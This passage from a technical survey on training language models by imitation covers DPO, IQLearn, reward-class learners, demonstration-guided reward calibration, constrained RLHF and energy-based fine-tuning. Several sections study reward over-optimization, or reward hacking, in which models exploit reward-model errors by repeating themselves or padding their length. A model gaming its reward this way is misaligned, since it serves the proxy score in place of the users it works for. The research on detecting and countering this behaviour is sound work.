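so the average update is the same as in SFT. The term disappears because every rollout gets the same reward. A discriminator or a set of features gives different rewards to different rollouts, so this result doesn't cover moment matching in general.

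Rollouts can't add information about what people prefer if their labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons as the policy. Yet they helped when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The offline version used the human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same data, and used the best and worst as a new pair. Both versions otherwise used the same starting model, optimizer and optimizer settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher at every dataset size they tried.

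The experiments tested several explanations for the advantage of online training. If extra samples made optimization easier, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the training set with new prompts made almost no difference. The advantage also didn't depend on the reward model having seen a wide variety of summaries, since an online round still improved the offline model when all the training summaries came from a single policy.

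The explanation they favor is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that judging a summary may be simpler than writing one. A simple reward takes fewer comparisons to learn, and reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches all policies. In line with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy.

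The hypothesis predicts that rollouts shouldn't help when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which take almost no planning to write, and the online advantage shrank to about 1 point at most. They also tried scoring summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference. A perfect judge would have to know the reference, and a model that knew it could copy it. The online round didn't improve the score, although there was still room to improve, since another pass of offline training raised it slightly.

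Both results fit the hypothesis, but both could have other explanations. Two-word summaries can differ less in quality, and a reward model may be bad at predicting overlap with a text it isn't given. The experiments also used preferences, so applying the hypothesis to demonstrations is an extrapolation. If it does apply, rollouts help because they let a learner use a simple reward when data is scarce, and this benefit doesn't depend on compounding errors.

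### Adding the next state to the likelihood

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested imitation from demonstrations directly. They started from inverse soft Q-learning (IQLearn), a method that matches the expert's distribution of states and actions without a separate discriminator. They showed that it amounts to minimizing the average of

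−log π(a | s) + λ (v(s) + log π(a | s) − γv(s′))²

over the demonstrations. The first term is the SFT loss. In the second, v(s) is the estimated value of the text so far, s′ is the text after the next token, and γ is the discount factor. This is a *temporal-difference* term because it compares values at successive steps. The expression in parentheses is, up to scale, the reward that the model implicitly assigns to the token, and the penalty keeps it small.

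Computing v requires no extra network, because v is the logarithm of the sum of the model's exponentiated logits (the raw scores that determine its token probabilities). SFT does not constrain v, since adding a constant to every logit changes v but not the probabilities. The new term links v at each position to the value at the next, so the training signal for a token also depends on the text that follows it. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary SFT.

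Wulfmeier and colleagues compared IQLearn with SFT on T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters, using news summaries and grade-school math problems. They also trained a PaLM 2 model on Reddit summaries, math and 285 million English-to-German translation examples. They describe IQLearn's gains in task performance on T5 as "small but notable", with a larger increase in response diversity. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT also increased diversity, but performance fell sharply when the bonus was large. On PaLM 2, IQLearn did better than SFT on all three tasks at low sampling temperatures, which make the most likely tokens even more likely to be chosen.

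It also took much less computation than methods that need rollouts. The table gives the time per training update in milliseconds.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQLearn | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Generating a batch of rollouts | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

GAIL needs the rollouts in the last row in addition to its own updates. SFT's speed advantage is partly due to its smaller batches. GAIL was also difficult to train. On T5 it worked only when it started from an SFT model, and on PaLM 2 it was hard to keep stable.

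The implicit rewards contained some information about quality. In a version of IQLearn with 10 percent rollouts, the total rewards of Reddit summaries had a rank correlation of 0.64 with ROUGE-1, another measure of word overlap. The correlation was 0.43 with a standard translation score and 0.17 with correctness in math, where only the final answer counts. For SFT, all the correlations were close to zero.

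The gains over SFT were larger when the target texts were longer and the datasets smaller, as one would expect if errors compound. But Wulfmeier and colleagues got these gains without using rollouts. When they added rollouts to IQLearn on the math problems, responses became considerably more diverse, but accuracy barely improved. They suggest that a model that can only append tokens can't fully recover from a mistake, so training it on its own mistakes doesn't help accuracy much.

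## Can a model answer as well as the expert without copying the expert's distribution?

SFT and IQLearn both aim to reproduce the expert's whole distribution of text, but for many questions a user needs only one correct response. A math problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats SFT as apprenticeship learning in which a whole response is a single action. Each response has an unknown reward between 0 and 1, and the goal is a policy whose average reward is within ε of the expert's, regardless of how often it gives each correct response.

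### What has to be simple, the expert or the reward?

Guarantees for SFT usually assume that the expert's policy belongs to a known class Π, and the number of demonstrations required grows with log |Π|. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward belongs to a known class R, and they don't restrict the expert. For medical answers, their assumption requires a model of what makes an answer correct, but not of how physicians write.

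The assumption about rewards is weaker if the expert is optimal, meaning that it always gives a response with the highest possible reward. A trainer can turn any policy class into a reward class that is no larger by defining a reward for each policy that is 1 for every response the policy might give and 0 for the rest. A learner that does well on the reward defined by the expert's policy also does well on the true reward, because an optimal expert gives only responses with the highest true reward.

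The class of possible expert policies is far larger than the class of rewards. Suppose a single reward counts 10 responses as correct for each of 100 prompts. On each prompt, an optimal expert could draw its responses from any nonempty subset of those 10. Even if every expert chose uniformly within its subsets, there would be 1,023¹⁰⁰ possible experts, or about 10³⁰¹. With infinitely many prompts, the class is infinite and the bound for SFT gives no guarantee.

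### Two ways for maximum likelihood to fail

In a simple example, there are two possible responses, "yes" and "no", and two candidate rewards. Under the strict reward, only "no" is correct ("no" scores 1 and "yes" scores 0), and under the lenient reward, both are correct. The strict reward is the true one, so the expert always answers "no". The trainer maximizes likelihood over all policies that are always correct under one reward or the other.

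A policy that maximizes the likelihood answers "no" to every prompt in the training data. Its answers to other prompts don't affect the likelihood, so a policy that answers "no" to the training prompts and "yes" to all others also maximizes it. The class includes this policy because the lenient reward permits it. If the training prompts make up 1 percent of those the model will face, this policy is right 1 percent of the time.

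That failure depends on a tie, since a policy that always answers "no" has the same likelihood. Joshi and colleagues remove the tie in another construction by allowing only one policy per reward, which chooses uniformly among the responses that reward accepts. Suppose that for a single prompt, a false reward accepts 100 responses and the true reward accepts 101, with only one response in common, which the expert always gives. That response has probability 1/100 under the false reward's policy and 1/101 under the true reward's policy, so maximum likelihood picks the false reward's policy however many demonstrations there are. That policy answers correctly 1 percent of the time.

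The two constructions show that a small reward class isn't enough to guarantee that maximum likelihood generalizes, but they don't show that SFT would fail with a real network. A network trained on the first example would probably answer "no" everywhere, and one trained on the second would learn to repeat the expert's response.

### A learner that hedges across rewards

Picking any one reward that fits the demonstrations doesn't work either, because the lenient reward fits them too. Joshi and colleagues first consider a majority vote among the rewards that fit, but this can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|. Their main learner gives every candidate reward a weight, starting at 1, and goes through the demonstrations once. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the expert is always correct, each round has four steps:

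1. Read the next prompt.
2. Choose the response for which the accepting rewards have the largest total weight.
3. Look at the expert's response. The learner gets no information about whether its own response was correct.
4. Set the weight of every reward that rejects the expert's response to zero. Double the weight of every reward that accepts the expert's response but rejects the learner's. Leave the other weights alone.

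The total weight never rises. In step 2, the learner chose a response with at least as much weight behind it as the expert's response had. Leaving aside the rewards that accept both, step 4 therefore removes at least as much weight as it adds. The true reward never drops to zero, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the starting total of |R|, so

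M ≤ log₂ |R|

With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how long it runs. To answer a new prompt after training, the final policy picks one of the m rounds at random and responds as the learner would have in that round.

Suppose there are three candidate rewards for medical replies. "Short" accepts replies under 150 words, "doctor" accepts replies that explain when to call a doctor, and "source" accepts replies that cite a source. The learner chooses between two replies each time.

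On the first prompt, one reply is short and mentions the doctor, while the other is long, mentions the doctor and cites a source. Each has a weight of 2, and the learner happens to choose the short one. The expert gives the long one. On the second prompt, one reply satisfies both of the remaining rewards and the other satisfies neither. The learner chooses the first, which must be correct whichever reward is true, and so does the expert. On the third prompt, one reply only mentions the doctor and the other only cites a source. The learner chooses the one that cites a source, because it has a weight of 2 and the other has a weight of 1.

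| Weights | Short | Doctor | Source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| After prompt 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After prompt 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After prompt 3, if the expert cites a source | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After prompt 3, if the expert mentions the doctor | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The learner's only mistake was on the first prompt if "source" is the true reward, and on the third if "doctor" is. The bound allows one mistake, since log₂ 3 is about 1.58.

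### How many demonstrations does it need?

For an optimal expert, Joshi and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the final policy's average reward is below the expert's by at most

(16 log |R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m

where the logarithms are to base 2. With a million rewards, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.04. Neither the number of possible responses nor the number of correct ones appears in the formula. The bound for SFT has the same form, with |Π| in place of |R| and smaller constants, so the new learner's advantage lies in what it assumes and not in its speed.

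An expert that sometimes gives an inferior response could eliminate the true reward in step 4. For this case, the learner uses a gentler update, multiplying each weight by

(1 + γ)ᵃ × (1 − γ)ᵇ

Here a is how far the learner's response falls below the best possible one under that reward, b is the same shortfall for the expert's response, and γ is a step size between 0 and 1. If the expert's average shortfall under the true reward is Δ, the gap is at most of order

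√(Δ log |R| / m) + log |R| / m

If the expert averages 0.1 below the best possible reward, the guarantee in the numerical example weakens from 0.04 to 0.25. The trainer also has to choose γ using an upper bound on Δ, and may not know a good bound.

Joshi and colleagues' method is closely related to Syed and Schapire's game, which they learned of while preparing their paper. If each candidate reward is a feature, a policy's feature expectations are its average scores under the candidates. The true reward puts a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the others. Syed and Schapire's method keeps the learner from falling far below the expert on any feature, so the learner can't fall far below the expert on the true reward either. The method still compares the learner's feature expectations with the expert's, but it allows the learner to exceed them.

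If the older method were adapted to single responses, its gap would be of order √(log |R| / m) even when the expert is optimal. It also makes several passes over the data, while the new learner makes one. The new learner's bound for optimal experts holds even if someone chooses the correct responses adaptively to make learning harder.

In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) also avoid assuming a simple expert, and instead assume structure in the environment. Joshi and colleagues believe this method, adapted to single responses, would need on the order of 1/ε⁴ demonstrations times the logarithm of the number of possible responses. That logarithm grows linearly with the length of the text.

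### When is the distribution worth having?

A model can earn as much reward as an expert even when it can't learn the expert's distribution. Suppose every response to every prompt is correct, so any policy earns the full reward without any demonstrations. There are two possible responses and 2m equally likely prompts, and the expert chose one response to each prompt by tossing a coin. After m demonstrations, at least half the prompts are still new, and no method can predict the expert's choices on those better than chance. Joshi and colleagues show that the average total variation distance from the expert is then at least 1/4, on a scale from 0 to 1. SFT depends on the fact that a real physician's responses are more predictable than coin tosses.

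They argue that users of a question-answering system rarely want the distribution, and that where people disagree, the model should give one comprehensive answer that reflects the uncertainty instead of imitating how often some group gives each answer. That suits a person who reads one answer, but some users need samples from the distribution. A writer who asks for ten story openings wants ten different ones, but in any given round the learner always gives the same response to the same prompt. If 60 percent of a population would answer yes to a survey question, a model that simulates respondents should answer yes 60 percent of the time, not every time. Some users also read the spread of a model's answers as a measure of its confidence, which works only if the frequencies reflect its uncertainty.

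A trainer can't enforce a particular mix of responses with a reward that scores one response at a time, because always giving the top-scoring response would maximize that reward. To get that mix, the trainer has to match the distribution or some chosen moments of it, as Khalifa and colleagues did with the share of biographies about women.

### Returning several responses

Someone who can run a program's tests or check a formal proof can ask for several responses and keep the best. Joshi and colleagues show that when the expert is optimal, a learner allowed k responses makes at most log |R| / log(k + 1) mistakes, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards. With a million candidates, allowing seven responses instead of one lowers the limit from 19 mistakes to 6.

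In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) report that returning multiple responses helps more when the expert is imperfect. Suppose one of two responses is correct, and the expert gives it 52 percent of the time. A learner that returns one response and wants to come within 0.01 of the expert has to find out which response the expert favors. Because the bias is so small, this takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 demonstrations. A learner that returns both responses needs none. They prove that, in general, single-response learners can't avoid needing on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations to come within ε of the expert, while learners that return two or more responses can do so with on the order of 1/ε, however bad the expert is.

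The learner chooses its responses one at a time. Each time, it picks the response with the most weight among rewards that no earlier choice satisfied, so the responses cover different possibilities. The learner then multiplies a reward's weight by 1 + k/4 if only the expert satisfied it, and by 3/4 if only the learner did. No weight reaches zero, so one bad demonstration can't eliminate the true reward. For rewards that range from 0 to 1, the learner splits each reward into a series of yes-or-no thresholds.

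The table gives the largest possible gap to the expert, calculated from the bounds in the two papers, for a million rewards, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05.

| Responses returned | Expert | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Optimal | 0.04 |
| 1 | Averages 0.1 below the best | 0.25 |
| 1 | Any | 0.72 |
| 2 | Any | 0.007 |
| 10 | Any | 0.003 |

The comparison favors the learner because it compares the best of the learner's k responses with a single response from the expert. A parent who receives two medical answers and can't tell which is right benefits little from the second one, and Chakraborty and Ma don't analyze imperfect verifiers. They also consider a stricter goal, in which one policy must do about as well as the expert under every reward in the class at once. The 1/ε rate still holds, but the further gain from raising k above two can disappear when ε is much smaller than 1/k.

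### Infinite classes and wrong classes

If R is infinite, log |R| is no longer useful. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) replaces it with a dimension that can be finite for infinite classes and equals the smallest mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee.

Some infinite classes of rewards are impossible to learn from demonstrations but trivial to learn by testing whether a response is correct. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses, 1, 2 and 3. Under all but one of the candidate rewards, response 1 is always correct, and either 2 or 3 is also correct, depending on the prompt. Under the exception, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. If the expert never gives response 1, the demonstrations contain no information about whether it is correct.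 On a new prompt, answering 1 fails under the exception, and guessing between 2 and 3 can fail half the time under the other rewards. Testing response 1 once would show whether it is always correct or never correct.

Even when an infinite class is learnable, learning it to error ε may take on the order of 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations, where ℓ is the largest number of correct responses to a prompt. If ℓ is 3, halving the error could require eight times as much data. The bound for finite classes, by contrast, does not depend on ℓ.

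A different problem arises when the reward class doesn't contain the true reward. Pour and colleagues consider one prompt, three responses and three candidate rewards, each of which rejects a different response. The expert gives each response a third of the time. Suppose one response is the odd one out. When the expert gives it, no other response is acceptable, and otherwise both of the others are. The best candidate reward is then wrong in a third of the rounds. The demonstrations look the same whichever response is the odd one, so in the worst case any learner is wrong in at least four-ninths of the rounds, one-ninth more than the best candidate, however much data it has.

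### From a list of rewards to a neural network

The number of demonstrations grows with log |R|, but a direct implementation takes memory and computing time proportional to |R|. A reward model with a billion 32-bit parameters can have 2 to the power of 32 billion settings, and the learner would need a weight for each. The bound is also uninformative at that size, since it guarantees a gap of 0.1 only with about 5 trillion demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that counting parameter settings is crude and leave open how to measure the complexity of such classes. Step 2 is also an obstacle, because it requires finding the best response among an astronomical number of possible texts.

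The theorems don't cover the obvious shortcut, which is to train as in GAIL, with a discriminator replacing the weights and reinforcement learning replacing the exact search. Joshi and colleagues expect that workable approximations exist, but their paper is purely theoretical. They don't know which reward class to use when pretraining supplies a policy but not a reward, or whether the result would be better than SFT. Chakraborty and Ma likewise assume exact maximization over a known, finite class. The analysis by Moulin and colleagues suggests a new loss function for using expert data to train critic networks, which estimate the value of actions.

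A short list of explicit rewards is more manageable. A developer with 1,000 candidate rubrics could store a weight for each. If one of those rubrics is right, the bound for an optimal expert guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 with about 4,500 demonstrations. The search for the best response would still be approximate.

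## What happens when a language model matches the expert's reward score?

The shortest possible list of features has one entry, and an obvious candidate is the score from a reward model. Developers who use RLHF already have one, so they don't have to invent features or search a class of rewards. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to match this score instead of maximizing it. If y_d is the demonstration for prompt x, a response y earns

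−(r(x, y) − r(x, y_d))²

where r is the reward model's score. The best possible result is 0, which the model gets when its response scores the same as the demonstration. Scoring two points too high costs as much as scoring two points too low, so the model gains nothing by exploiting the reward model's errors to push its score past the expert's. It could still exploit them to reach the expert's score.

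The researchers call this *reward calibration from demonstration*. They optimize it with PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, but without a KL penalty. Their three experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the results are better evidence about the objective than about current models.

### Log-likelihood and movie reviews

The first experiment used a score that is easy to exploit, the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of Llama 2 gives to a response. The prompts were 64-token openings of Wikipedia passages, and the demonstrations were the real continuations. Human text averaged −1.95. Llama 2's own text averaged −2.28 and became less likely as it got longer, much like the drift that Braverman and colleagues had measured. SFT barely reduced this drift. Maximizing the score raised the average to −0.19, but the model did this by repeating itself, as in one article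 that said over and over that a house's design was inspired by the same house.

Matching gave an average score of −1.94, which stayed level even in texts much longer than those in training. A larger Llama 2 model classified 33 percent of the matched texts as human-written, compared with 20 percent for the original model, 1 percent for the model trained to maximize the score, and 73 percent for real articles. So the matched text was as predictable as human writing but was classified as human-written less than half as often. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.96 did just as well without any training, but the advantage of matching was that it didn't require a search for the right temperature.

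In the second experiment, Llama 2 continued positive movie reviews from their first 10 tokens. The score came from DistilBERT, a small classifier that rates how positive a review is.

| | Average score | Judged positive | Judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| Llama 2 before training | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| SFT | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Maximizing, no KL penalty | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
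| Maximizing, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| Maximizing, β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| Matching | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

Maximizing the reward without a penalty clearly led to overoptimization. With β = 0.3, the model's average reward matched the expert's, as one would expect if RLHF with the right β is a form of moment matching. Rita and colleagues had to try several values to find that β, whereas matching required no search. But the run with β = 0.1 did slightly better than matching on both of the judge's measures, even though its average reward was well above the expert's. The judge's verdicts depended heavily on the wording of its instructions, and Rita and colleagues trust it mainly to detect extreme failures. By that standard, the 9 percent result is meaningful, but the difference between 68 and 74 percent probably isn't.

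### The same score in three times as many words

The third experiment used the task of summarizing Reddit posts. Rita and colleagues kept 22,000 posts for which annotators had confidently preferred one of two summaries, and used the preferred summary as the demonstration. The policy was Alpaca, a version of the original Llama trained to follow instructions. The reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, was trained on human preferences that included this dataset. The last four columns show the percentage of summaries that the judge said fit each description.

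| | Reward score | Tokens | Good | Accurate | Human-like | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 94% | 91% | 80% | 41% |
| Alpaca before training | 0.45 | 115 | 56% | 80% | 94% | 89% |
| SFT | 0.03 | 44 | 76% | 70% | 50% | 74% |
| SFT, then DPO | 3.84 | 128 | 99% | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| Maximizing, no KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| Maximizing, β = 0.12 | 3.92 | 136 | 99% | 99% | 96% | 89% |
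| Matching the score | 4.17 | 138 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Maximizing score − 0.005 × tokens | 4.68 | 50 | 99% | 99% | 94% | 44% |
| Matching the score and the length | 4.23 | 39 | 99% | 99% | 96% | 40% |

The matched model's average score was almost exactly the expert's, but its summaries were more than three times as long. Alpaca already wrote 115-token summaries before training, and the objective matched only the average score, leaving other statistics, such as length, unconstrained.

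Rita and colleagues then added length as a second score. They computed a squared difference for each score, put the two on a common scale and added them. The summaries shrank to 39.4 tokens, compared with 40.2 for the demonstrations, and the reward score stayed close to its target.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee explains why it helps to match the second score too. Suppose readers' true reward is the reward model's score minus 0.05 points per token. The demonstrations then earn 2.13. The model that matched both scores earns 2.26, the model that matched only the reward model's score earns −2.73, and the unpenalized maximizer earns 0.88. Matching both scores gives this result even if nobody knows the size of the deduction.

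The usual alternative is to maximize a weighted sum and tune the weight. With a deduction of 0.005 points per token, this method came close to the demonstrations on the judge's measures. Rita and colleagues varied the deduction to trace the best reward score attainable at each length, and found that the demonstrations were on this frontier. Maximization with the right weight could therefore reach the same point. Collecting demonstrations of the desired balance avoids the search for the weight, and avoiding it would be more useful with many scores than with two.

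Plain maximization did no visible harm on this task. Its summaries scored 5.64, well above the expert's, and the judge rated them about as highly as the matched model's. They were also shorter. Rita and colleagues suggest that the reward model was good enough to be maximized without harming the summaries. But most ratings were 99 percent or more, so the judge couldn't have revealed a small loss of quality.

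A tuned KL penalty gave almost the same result as matching the score alone, including the excess length. DPO's results depended on the starting model. When it started directly from Alpaca, the judge rated only 16 percent of its summaries as good. After SFT, it came close to the expert's score, but its summaries grew from 44 tokens to 70 after 200 steps and 128 after 4,000. The 200-step checkpoint was the best compromise, with a score of 3.64.

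SFT did the opposite of score matching. It matched the expert's length but not the expert's reward score, and it scored below even the untrained model. A model that fitted the demonstrations well would match both, so SFT may have been a weak baseline here. SFT also used less information, because score matching relied on a reward model trained on rejected summaries as well as preferred ones.

### Squaring before averaging

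The objective differs from moment matching in one respect, because it squares the difference for each response and then averages. The following derivation and examples are not from the paper. For a single prompt, let s be the score of the model's response and d the score of the demonstration, with averages m_s and m_d. Then

s − d = (m_s − m_d) + (s − m_s) − (d − m_d)

The model writes without seeing the demonstration, so s and d are independent. When both sides are squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish:

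E[(s − d)²] = (m_s − m_d)² + Var(s) + Var(d)

The model can't change Var(d), which is zero if the prompt has a single fixed demonstration. Training therefore minimizes the squared gap in means plus the variance of the model's own scores. Pure moment matching would minimize only the squared gap.

Suppose that demonstrations for some kind of prompt score 2 or 6 equally often.

| Model's scores | Squared gap in means | Variance of model's scores | Average cost |
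|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Always 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 or 6, equally often | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 or 8, equally often | 0 | 16 | 20 |

The average loss includes 4 points for the variance of the demonstrations. Faithful imitation has twice the loss of always scoring 4, a score the expert never gets, and a higher loss than always scoring 5, which has the wrong mean. Under pure moment matching, "always 5" would be the only one of the four policies with a nonzero loss.

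If the score measured quality perfectly, a more consistent model with the same average would be no worse. The variance term also doesn't require the texts to be alike, since very different texts can all score 4. The problem is worse for yes-or-no features. In the medical example from the beginning, the expert was brief 60 percent of the time, but no single response can score 0.6. A model that imitates the expert has an average squared difference of 0.48, while a model that is always brief has one of 0.40. Minimizing the squared difference would therefore lead a model to make the expert's more common choice every time, and its average would not match the expert's.

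The published results don't show an obvious loss of variety in scores. Rita and colleagues compared the model's distribution of scores over all prompts with that of the demonstrations. When they matched score alone, the KL divergence was only 0.04 for both movie reviews and summaries. This doesn't rule out a loss of variety within each prompt, because scores can vary widely across prompts even if the model always gets the same score on each one. When they matched score and length together, the KL divergence averaged 0.39 across the two, although both means were close to their targets. Lengths that varied too little could explain this, but so could other mismatches.

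The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt. Rita and colleagues propose addressing this limitation by training a model to predict the demonstration's score from the prompt. It follows from the derivation that if the prediction were exactly m_d, the objective would change only by the constant Var(d), so the best policy would be the same.

Removing the variance term requires averaging over the model's responses before squaring, as Jelassi and colleagues do with features taken from inside a neural network.

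### Other ways to set the target

A trainer without demonstrations could look for the score at which overoptimization begins. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this the *proxy point* in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely a reply's wording matches a reference reply, and the intent reward measures whether the two replies have the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged six other automatic measures of word overlap and diversity. This average rose and then fell as they maximized either reward. They fitted a surface to the results and took its peak, at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, as the joint proxy point.

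They tested four ways to use these values:

- Maximize both rewards, but cap each at its proxy point.
- Stay close to the original model while keeping each reward at or above its proxy point.
- Stay close to the original model while holding each reward's average exactly at its proxy point.
- Penalize the squared deviation of each reward from its proxy point, with fixed weights.

Holding the averages at the proxy points gave the best final evaluation score, and keeping them at or above those points scored slightly lower. The cap did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable optimization. The squared penalty, which has the same form as Rita and colleagues' objective but with fixed targets, also did worse. The variance term may have contributed to its lower score, but the methods differed in other ways, including how they weighted the rewards.

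The best method solves the constrained problem whose solution is an exponential tilt. During training, it learns the multipliers that weight the rewards, so the trainer doesn't have to choose them. A multiplier can become negative, which turns a reward that overshoots its target into a penalty. The method also remained more stable than ordinary PPO when training ran three times as long.

Finding the targets is harder. Thresholds 10 percent too high or too low gave worse results, and locating the proxy points took 10 training runs and repeated measurements of true quality. Searching within a single run reduced the computation but still needed those measurements. Demonstrations avoid this work, but there is no reason to expect an expert's average score to fall at the proxy point. In the movie reviews, the model with β = 0.1 scored half a point above the expert with no apparent harm.

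Later researchers seem to have adapted these ideas more often than they have rerun them, although *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes the constrained method, with a single learned reward model, among its baselines. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, also compare the model's score with that of a reference response, but they don't penalize a higher score. Their reward is

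1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the reference response's score. Equaling the reference earns 0.5, beating it by three points earns 0.95, and another three points add less than 0.05. The model can therefore surpass the reference, but has little reason to chase extreme scores.

Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, was trained on a general set of preferences. In length-adjusted comparisons judged by a language model, the version trained to match the expert's reward score beat the SFT model 70.8 percent of the time. PPO on the raw score won 0.1 percent of the time. Rescaling scores to the range seen so far won 67.0 percent of the time, so much of the benefit may come from keeping the reward bounded. Matching the expert's score helped less with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a separate value network as PPO does.

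*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the target directly, as a desired frequency for each category of response. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B solved math problems in any of five languages, after SFT had given it a nearly even mix of them. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone then concentrated its answers in Chinese on grade-school problems and in Spanish on competition problems.

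The simplest reward Kulkarni and colleagues give a response is the target frequency of its category minus the current frequency. If the target for Hindi is 20 percent and 10 percent of the sampled solutions are in Hindi, each of those solutions earns 0.1. They prove that, with exact frequencies, training on this reward follows the gradient of the squared gap between the target and current frequencies. The method averages over solutions before comparing them with the target, so the model can mix languages across solutions without a variance penalty. Rewards based on the KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence brought the model's frequencies closer to uneven targets.

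These frequencies are also moments chosen by hand. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses demonstrations again and replaces the single reward score with several chosen features and a discriminator.

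## What happens when a language model matches thousands of neural features of the expert's text?

A trainer who chooses features by hand can easily leave out an important one. This happened when a model matched the expert's reward score but wrote summaries three times as long. Jelassi and colleagues instead take thousands of features from a language model's internal activations. In their method, *energy-based fine-tuning* (EBFT), the model being trained writes short rollouts, and training moves the rollouts' average activations toward those of the demonstrations. The name comes from a version with a KL penalty, whose solution is an exponential tilt of the base model, but their experiments left the penalty out.

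### A loss that needs one demonstration per prompt

For a prompt x, let μ_π(x) be the average of φ over the model's responses and μ_E(x) the average over the expert's. The *feature-matching loss* is

L_FM = E[‖μ_π(x) − μ_E(x)‖²]

where the outer average runs over prompts. Abbeel and Ng compared averages over all situations at once. This loss compares them prompt by prompt, so a model can't make up for long answers to one question with short answers to another.

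Most datasets contain only one demonstration y for each prompt, so nobody knows μ_E(x). EBFT uses the features of that one demonstration in its place:

L_CFM = E[‖μ_π(x) − φ(x, y)‖²]

The difference inside this loss is the sum of μ_π(x) − μ_E(x) and μ_E(x) − φ(x, y). The second part averages to zero over the expert's responses, so when we square the sum, the cross term vanishes:

L_CFM = L_FM + E[Var(φ(x, y) | x)]

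The last term measures how much the expert's responses to the same prompt vary. Training can't change it, so the two losses have the same gradient and the same best policy.

Unlike Rita and colleagues' objective, this loss doesn't penalize variety in the model's own responses, because it averages their features before squaring. In the constructed example where the expert is brief 60 percent of the time, a model that is brief with probability m has a loss of (m − 0.6)² + 0.24. The loss is 0.24 for imitating the expert and 0.40 for always being brief, which scored better than imitation under the earlier objective.

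Because of this offset, even a perfect model has a loss above zero. Jelassi and colleagues also prove, under a mild assumption about how the trainer picks the prompts, that the offset never shrinks as responses get longer. In their plot, an SFT model's loss rises with length, but a perfect model's loss could rise too, so it is more informative to compare different models at the same length.

### From the loss to a reward

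Expanding the square for one prompt gives

‖μ_π − φ(y)‖² = μ_π · μ_π − 2μ_π · φ(y) + ‖φ(y)‖²

The last term is constant. For the others, policy-gradient methods use the identity

∇E[g(ŷ)] = E[g(ŷ) ∇log π(ŷ | x)]

where ŷ is a rollout and g is any fixed function of it. The gradient of the loss is then −E[r(ŷ) ∇log π(ŷ | x)], with

r(ŷ) = 2φ(ŷ) · φ(y) − 2φ(ŷ) · μ_π

Minimizing the loss is therefore reinforcement learning with r as the reward. The first term of r is large for rollouts close to the demonstration. The second term subtracts each rollout's similarity to what the model usually writes, which encourages diversity.

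This reward is closely related to the projection method, although the comparison is derived here and does not come from the paper. The reward equals w · φ(ŷ), with w = 2(φ(y) − μ_π). The average of w over the expert's responses is 2(μ_E − μ_π), twice the weight vector that Abbeel and Ng used in each round. Like the method of Ho and colleagues, EBFT changes the policy only slightly for each new reward, but it has separate weights for every prompt.

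The trainer estimates μ_π from the other rollouts for the same prompt. With n rollouts, rollout j earns

r_j = 2φ_j · φ(y) − (2/(n − 1)) × Σ φ_j · φ_i

where the sum runs over the other rollouts i. Here is a constructed example with three rollouts and a demonstration whose features are (0.8, 0.6).

| Rollout | Features | Closeness | Similarity to the others | Reward | Reward minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
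| A | (1, 0) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
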